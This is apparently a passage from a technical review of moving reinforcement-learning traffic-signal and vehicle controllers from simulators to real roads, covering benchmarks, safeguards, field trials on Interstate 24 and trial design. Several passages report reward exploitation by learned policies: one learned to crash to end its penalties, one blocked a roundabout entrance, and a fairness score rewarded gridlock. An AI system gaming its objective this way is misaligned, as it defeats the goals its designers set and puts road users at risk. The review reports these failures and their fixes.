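| PPO, no randomisation | 13.7 m | 206 s | 3.5 s |
| Domain randomisation | 10.0 m | 137 s | 3.4 s |
| MAML | 9.4 m | 98 s | 4.9 s |
| MAML, five more episodes in VISSIM | 9.5 m | 101 s | 4.7 s |

Domain randomisation shortened queues by about 27% without making pedestrians wait longer. The randomised ranges were fairly narrow, and the detector errors in the test came from the same ranges as those in training. This may be why the method did better here than in many of the Sim2Signal tests, where some faults were far more severe.

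MAML achieved a higher total reward, but partly by favouring vehicles over pedestrians, who waited about 40% longer than under the baseline. It was also harder to train and failed to learn until the researchers halved the episode length. The five extra episodes in VISSIM improved its reward in two of the three detector settings and reduced it in the third. Müller and Sabatelli suggest this happened because faulty detectors also corrupt the reward. A policy that learns on the street has to calculate its reward from the same unreliable readings it uses to choose phases.

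One study argues that a policy which transfers from one traffic simulator (SUMO) to another (VISSIM) is highly likely to perform similarly on a real street. Its evidence is too narrow to support that, because it tested the transfer at only one junction and did not compare the policy with a conventional controller.

### Goals that training leaves out

The Lemgo policies could trade pedestrians' time for drivers' time because the reward included both. A simulator may not measure other goals at all. CityFlow, for example, does not calculate emissions. In the reward tests, Al Rafi and colleagues therefore used SUMO to score policies on four objectives that the policies had not trained on. Three gave the most weight to carbon dioxide, safety or fairness, and the fourth used only ordinary traffic measures.

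On every network and in every setting, direct transfer scored worse than a policy trained in SUMO on the objective itself, so the missing goals always lowered the score.

Safety was difficult to measure because SUMO's vehicles do not crash. The researchers counted near-misses instead, using the time to collision:

TTC = d/(v_f − v_l)

The time to collision is d / (v_f − v_l), where d is the distance between two cars and v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars. If the cars are 6 metres apart, with the follower travelling at 8 metres per second and the leader at 3, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. A time below 1.5 seconds counts as a conflict. This measure covers only rear-end conflicts, so it leaves out those involving crossing traffic or pedestrians.

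At first, the fairness measure compared how many vehicles had got through a junction from each approach. If 40 cars had left one queue and 10 another, the unfairness was 30. In gridlock, where perhaps two cars had left each queue, it was zero. A policy that jammed the junction could therefore score better than one that served drivers fairly. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time. A road agency that writes its own objective could make a similar mistake, and training would tend to produce a policy that exploits it.

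Of the three remedies for missing goals, only reward inference improved on direct transfer. It runs several short test policies and uses their total scores to estimate each goal's weight. Suppose one policy has a queue cost of 4, a waiting cost of 2 and a weighted total of 8, while another has costs of 2 and 5 and a weighted total of 12. The weights must be 1 for queues and 2 for waiting. It then retrains the policy in CityFlow with the estimated weights.

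The comparison favours reward inference, because it keeps the original policy as a candidate and so cannot do worse than direct transfer. The other two remedies lacked this safeguard, and both did worse than direct transfer. If a simulator does not calculate emissions, reward inference cannot train on them directly and can only use related measures, such as queues.

### Estimating a change or learning to tolerate it

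Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the best remedies usually estimate what has changed. For delays, the successful methods predicted the later traffic, and for detector faults, reconstruction had the lowest median gap. Driver behaviour was an exception, as estimating the new parameters did only about as well as domain randomisation.

The benchmark may underestimate how much randomisation can help. In robotics, randomisation often worked best when the policy could use memory to infer its current conditions, but Al Rafi and colleagues list no recurrent policy among their 18 methods.

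Delays did the most harm and forbidden phase changes some of the least, but remedies worked well for both, so a large loss was not necessarily hard to recover. Losses and gains also depended on congestion. The two congested Bullhead City networks lost the most from transfer and gained the most from remedies, while the quiet Ingolstadt junction had little to gain and sometimes got worse with remedies.

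The choice of base controller mattered less. With the best remedy in each case, the remaining gaps in travel time for DQN and PressLight were within a factor of two of each other 76% of the time. A factor of two is a loose standard, but the similarity suggests that the results do not depend on one learning algorithm.

The benchmark applies only one part of the gap at a time, and its four combined settings mix only detector faults. A real junction may have short-range detectors, late signals and snow on the same day. Delayed-Q's predictions, for example, start from the current traffic, so they may be worse when half the detectors have failed. The benchmark also didn't test any of the remedies on real streets.

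### Comparison with fixed timings and max-pressure

A remedy can improve a learned policy and still leave it worse than a simple controller. The benchmark's appendix includes results for max-pressure and for fixed timings that give each phase 30 seconds. Fixed timings use no detectors, so detector faults cannot affect them.

For DQN, the appendix covers 160 combinations of road network and detector fault. Average travel time was shorter under max-pressure than under the directly transferred policy in 106 of them, and shorter under fixed timings in 92. The table shows how widely the results varied. The best remedy is whichever one worked best in each case, which a city could not know beforehand.

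| Average travel time | DQN, direct transfer | DQN, best remedy | Fixed timings | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, one signal, random errors (standard deviation 10) | 1,448 s | 135 s | 183 s | 130 s |
| Tempe, 16 signals, 10-metre range | 866 s | 403 s | 133 s | 507 s |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals, 20-metre range | 1,419 s | 1,125 s | 559 s | 646 s |
| Ingolstadt, seven signals, 50% failure rate | 750 s | 241 s | 107 s | 107 s |
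| Cologne, three signals, 20% failure rate | 82 s | 88 s | 169 s | 1,353 s |

In fault-free SUMO simulations of the 16-signal Tempe network, the DQN policy averaged 82 seconds, compared with 133 seconds for fixed timings. With a 10-metre detector range, the policy was about three times as slow as fixed timings, even with the best remedy. The fixed timings were also a fairly weak baseline, because they were not tuned to each junction as a city's might be.

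Max-pressure is also a risky choice when detectors fail completely. It relies on measured queues, so if a failed detector reports zero, it may never give the cars waiting there a green light. In the 40 tests with failed detectors, it beat the transferred policy only 15 times. On the Cologne network with three signals, a 5% failure rate raised its average to 1,257 seconds. A controller that switches to fixed timings when its detectors stop working would avoid the worst of these results.

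### Drivers who change route and demand that changes over years

A better traffic signal can change the traffic it controls, whereas a better robot policy leaves the weight of the robot's arm the same. Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes on a main road and 12 on a parallel street. If a new controller cuts the trip on the parallel street to 9 minutes, some drivers will switch to it. The signals on that street then receive more cars than they did in training, and part of the time saved is lost. Sim2Signal can't show this effect because it uses the same demand in CityFlow and SUMO.

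If d(π) is the demand that results once drivers have adjusted to policy π, the policy's long-run return is J(π, d(π)). Training with a fixed demand d₀ maximises J(π, d₀), so it may not find the policy with the best long-run return. The difference between the two returns may take time to appear, because drivers first have to discover that a route has become faster. A short test could therefore give a better result than the controller would achieve months later.

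Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the signals. Müller and Sabatelli point out that traffic volumes shift when schools and businesses open or close, so a simulator built from old counts becomes less accurate. Some counts are uncertain from the start, such as those estimated from passing Bluetooth devices. They trained on volumes up to 18% above normal. If traffic grew by 3% a year, it would exceed that range in the sixth year.

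Robots also change, but engineers can stop a robot, remeasure it and repeat the same test. A city would have to collect new traffic counts while the controller was running, and it could not recreate last year's traffic to find out whether the policy or the demand had changed delays.

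## Field trials of learned traffic controllers

Policies trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator have set speed limits and driven cars on a real motorway, but policies for traffic lights still lack a controlled test on a street. In *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to learned signal control, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed such a controller. Müller and Sabatelli repeated the point in 2023, and all the later signal experiments described above took place in simulators.

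Other kinds of adaptive control have run on roads for decades. Many traffic lights follow fixed rules that respond to detectors, and some use a prediction program to search for good timings. On motorways, a Dutch system called SPECIALIST used a theory of traffic waves to set speed limits along 14 km of the A12 and dissolved nearly 80% of the waves it acted on. Engineers designed these systems by hand, so their success is weak evidence about whether a policy trained in simulation will transfer.

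### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

On 8 March 2024, a learned policy took over the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Every 30 seconds, the policy sets the limit on each of 67 sign gantries to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, aiming to slow drivers down before they reach a queue. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the launch, and the same team evaluated the first months of operation a year later.

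They trained the policy in TransModeler, a simulator that models individual vehicles, on seven miles of the same motorway with eight signs and one busy slip road. Traffic was heavy for the first simulated hour and half as heavy for the second. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the limits. All the signs share one set of weights, as the junctions do in IG-RL, so a policy trained on eight signs could run on 67. Each sign receives the speed and density of traffic from two nearby sensors and the limit chosen for the next sign downstream.

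The team then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the 17-mile westbound road, with several bottlenecks and different rates of driver compliance. Before deployment they added four safeguards:

- **Gradual steps.** US standards let the limit fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The signs choose in order, starting downstream, and the program removes any option that would break the rule. If one sign shows 40, the sign before it can show at most 50.
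- **Matching the traffic.** When the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, the program replaces its choice with a limit close to the measured speed.
- **Legal maximum.** Some stretches have a maximum of 55 or 65 mph, and the program lowers any limit above it.
- **No isolated peaks.** If three signs in a row would show 30, 60 and 50, the program lowers the 60 to 50.

The matching rule makes the limits easy to explain to drivers, but it rules out some strategies for breaking up traffic waves. The policy therefore had fewer options on the road than in training.

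From 1 January until the launch, the policy ran on live sensor data without controlling the signs. The team used this kind of trial to refine the safeguards. The traffic centre's software also checks every limit before the signs display it.

### How often the safeguards stepped in

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 34 million decisions from the first six months. The signs showed the policy's own choice "up to 98%" of the time. That figure leaves out the signs with a lower legal maximum and includes quiet hours, when the right limit is usually obvious. With all signs included, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. In the eastbound rush hour, the safeguards changed about one decision in seven, even excluding the signs with lower maximums.

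In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues also compared sensor readings sampled from ten simulated runs and ten real rush hours. The simulated runs closely resembled one another, real traffic varied from day to day, and the difference between simulation and reality was larger than the variation within either. They call the policy robust to this mismatch because the safeguards seldom intervened. But the safeguards check only whether a limit is acceptable, so a poor limit can still pass.

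### Warnings and crashes

A better test compared the policy with the rule-based program it had replaced. Along a four-mile section, 276 roadside cameras measured speeds in much finer detail than the radar sensors that supply the policy's data. Zhang and colleagues used the camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to calculate the speeds a driver would have encountered between one sign and the next. If the driver would have slowed to below 30 mph, the first sign should have shown 30.

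The learned policy gave this warning 88.6% of the time and the rule-based program 74.4%. Fewer than 2% of either program's warnings were false. The rule-based program ran only in the background while the learned policy controlled traffic, so the test shows which program recognised slow traffic better, but not which would have produced better traffic.

When the team scored the policy with the same radar data that the policy used as input, they measured a success rate of 98.0%, nearly ten points too high. A city could make the same mistake by judging a signal controller with the detectors that the controller uses, because any vehicle the detectors miss is left out of both the controller's input and its score.

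The evidence on crashes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before and the year after the variable limits began in June 2023. They separated crashes that happened when the nearest sign showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one, from crashes in free-flowing traffic.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
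| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% reduction in the crash rate reported in the paper's abstract appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. If crashes occur independently, a difference as large as that between 18.4 and 15.8 crashes a month would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

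Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier incident, fell by more than chance would likely explain. But the learned policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of that year, and the rule-based program controlled them before that, so the figures cannot show how much of any improvement came from learning.

### One hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 Nissan Rogues with learned controllers into morning traffic on Interstate 24. Dense traffic there often moves in stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance travels backwards. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb some of the wave and save fuel for itself and the cars behind it.

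In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe training the controllers in a simulation where a lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24. Behind it were one car driven by the controller and 24 cars that followed a standard model of human driving. The first version of the controller was penalised for its own fuel use and uneven acceleration, and it learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. The researchers removed this behaviour by also penalising the fuel used by the cars behind it and training over longer periods.

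Early versions of the controller set the car's acceleration directly, which the team could do on only a few vehicles. The final version adjusted the speed and following distance settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, so it could run on the whole fleet and keep the manufacturer's safety systems. Drivers found some of the controller's changes uncomfortable, so the team limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and always within 20 to 73 mph. Trained drivers stayed at the wheel.

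Several problems were unrelated to the driving policy. The controllers were supposed to work only westbound, but small GPS errors in stationary traffic made some cars appear to be heading east. A central server that recommended target speeds went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday was the only day when the full fleet ran and the team listed no faults.

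In one simulated traffic jam, controlling 4% of the cars improved fuel economy by 9.1%. The effect on real traffic was much harder to measure because nobody could observe the same morning without the controlled cars. Traffic varied too much between days for a fair comparison, and rain affected Tuesday, the only day without controlled cars. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car.

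Vehicles close behind a controlled car had steadier speeds and burned less fuel per second. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. This is consistent with a smoothing effect, but there are other possible explanations. Vehicles near a controlled car also drove more slowly, and a slower car burns less fuel per second even if it burns as much per mile. Dense traffic puts more vehicles close behind each controlled car, so distance partly reflects congestion. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

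### Miniature cars with and without noise

In an earlier experiment, Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) compared policies trained with and without variation, which neither motorway trial did. Their paper, *Simulation to Scaled City*, describes tests with 1/25-scale cars in a model city at the University of Delaware. They trained two cars to lead short lines of traffic into a roundabout from different entrances. The best strategy was for one leader to slow down so that the other line could pass first.

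The researchers trained one policy in SUMO without noise and another with random noise in its observations and accelerations, a simple form of domain randomisation. In the simulator, both learned the strategy and earned almost the same final reward. Without the penalties in the reward, a policy learned to block one entrance, because cars waiting outside the simulated area did not count towards the score and the remaining traffic could move very fast.

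| Model city | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| No learned cars | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Learned, no noise | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Learned, with noise | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

On the physical cars, the policy trained without noise sometimes caused collisions and pile-ups, while the policy trained with noise merged the two lines smoothly each time. The two policies had performed similarly in simulation but very differently on the hardware, as OpenAI's block policies had. The figures are less certain because they come from three trials of each learned policy and only one trial without learned cars.

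The cars also started from almost the same positions each time, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge limited the test. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) describes a later experiment in the same city in which the cars started after random delays.

The test included real motors, friction and delays, but no human drivers. Unlike on a city street, the other cars followed the same type of driving model as in training, and an overhead camera system located every car to within a millimetre.

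### Four obstacles for traffic lights

Chen and colleagues group the obstacles to learned signal control under detection, communication, compliance and the mix of road users. The motorway trials give some idea of how serious each is.

Learned signal controllers most often take queue lengths as input, which a city may not be able to measure accurately. On Interstate 24, replacing the radar readings with finer camera data would have raised the share of correct warnings from 88.6% to 94.0% with no change to the policy. But at the Lemgo junction that Müller and Sabatelli modelled, a camera failed to detect a vehicle on a rainy night.

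Traffic signals that coordinate have to exchange messages, and most research does not account for messages that arrive late or get lost. The server failures in the 100-car test show how easily this can happen, even when engineers are watching. A signal controller needs a safe way to keep operating when messages stop arriving.

A road agency must know that a controller will follow minimum green times and other rules, and its engineers must be able to understand and adjust the timings. The Interstate 24 safeguards enforced the rules without retraining the policy. In Lemgo, the engineers' program does the same for signals and also enforces the pause that lets the junction clear between conflicting phases. These checks keep a policy's actions within the rules, but engineers still cannot use them to find out why the policy chose those actions.

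Most simulations contain identical cars. Real streets also have pedestrians, cyclists, buses and ambulances, and a controller has to detect each of them and treat them fairly. The motorway trials provide little evidence about this because their controllers dealt only with motor traffic. Müller and Sabatelli trained the Lemgo policies with simulated pedestrians and cyclists but did not test them on the street.

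### Moving from a simulator to a street

A city could deal with these obstacles in stages, replacing one simulated part at a time.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated site model | Street layout, signal plan and recorded demand | Whether the policy beats the existing timings in known conditions |
| Hardware in the loop | The signal controller as well | Late responses, refused requests and lost messages |
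| Running in the background | Traffic and detectors | Faulty readings and unreasonable choices |
| Limited operation | Everything, at a few junctions or hours | How traffic responds, and how often the safeguards intervene |
| Controlled comparison | Everything | How much the policy changes travel times |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real signal controller to a simulated junction. The simulator sends the controller artificial detector readings, the policy requests a phase, and the controller determines when the lights change. This would expose the delays that were so harmful in Sim2Signal before they could affect road users. Al Rafi and colleagues mention such tests on commercial controllers, as well as calibrated site models, but point out that each project deals with one site and tests the whole system at once, which makes it hard to tell which measures help.

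Running the learned policy in the background was useful on Interstate 24, but it would reveal less about a traffic light. Suppose the existing controller gives the side road a green light when the learned policy would have kept the main road moving. The side road empties and a queue forms on the main road. From then on, the policy is responding to traffic that its own choices would not have produced. Engineers can check whether each choice is sensible, but they cannot tell from those choices how long trips would have taken if the policy had been in control.

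Limited operation is the first stage that tests the policy's effect on real traffic. The city could begin at one junction outside rush hour, with a program that blocks illegal signal changes and returns to fixed timings when detectors or communications fail. The city should record every intervention, because if the junction runs on fixed timings for much of the day, the trial has not shown that the policy can control it.

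### How many days a comparison needs

The final stage compares the learned controller with well-tuned existing timings. If a city compared travel times before and after the switch, anything else that changed in the meantime would also affect the result. Traffic on Interstate 24 grew by 6.6% between the two years in the crash study. On a busy street, growth like that could hide a real improvement, and more data would not solve the problem.

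Running the two controllers on different days avoids most of this. The city should randomize the order within each week, so that neither controller runs every Monday, and switch at night, when there are no queues to carry over.

The number of days depends on how much travel times vary from day to day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% standard, each controller needs about

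n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

days, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily averages. Suppose trips along a street take 120 seconds on average, the daily average has a standard deviation of 12 seconds, and the city wants to detect a saving of 6 seconds, or 5%. Then n = 15.7 × 4, or about 63 days for each controller. On weekdays alone, the trial would last about 25 weeks.

Measuring more cars each day would barely shorten the trial, because all the cars on one day share the same weather and demand. Adjusting for traffic volume could help much more. If volume explained three-quarters of the day-to-day variance, the standard deviation would halve to 6 seconds and each controller would need only 16 days. Without this adjustment, a trial with three days per controller could reliably detect only differences of about 27 seconds or more.

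Switching also gives drivers no reason to settle into new routes, so the city would have to keep measuring after it adopted the controller.

Safety takes far longer to measure than travel time. At the Interstate 24 rate of 18.4 crashes a month, reliably detecting a 14% reduction would take about 40 months of data before the change and another 40 after. A single junction has far fewer crashes than 17 miles of motorway, so a trial there would have to rely on near-misses.
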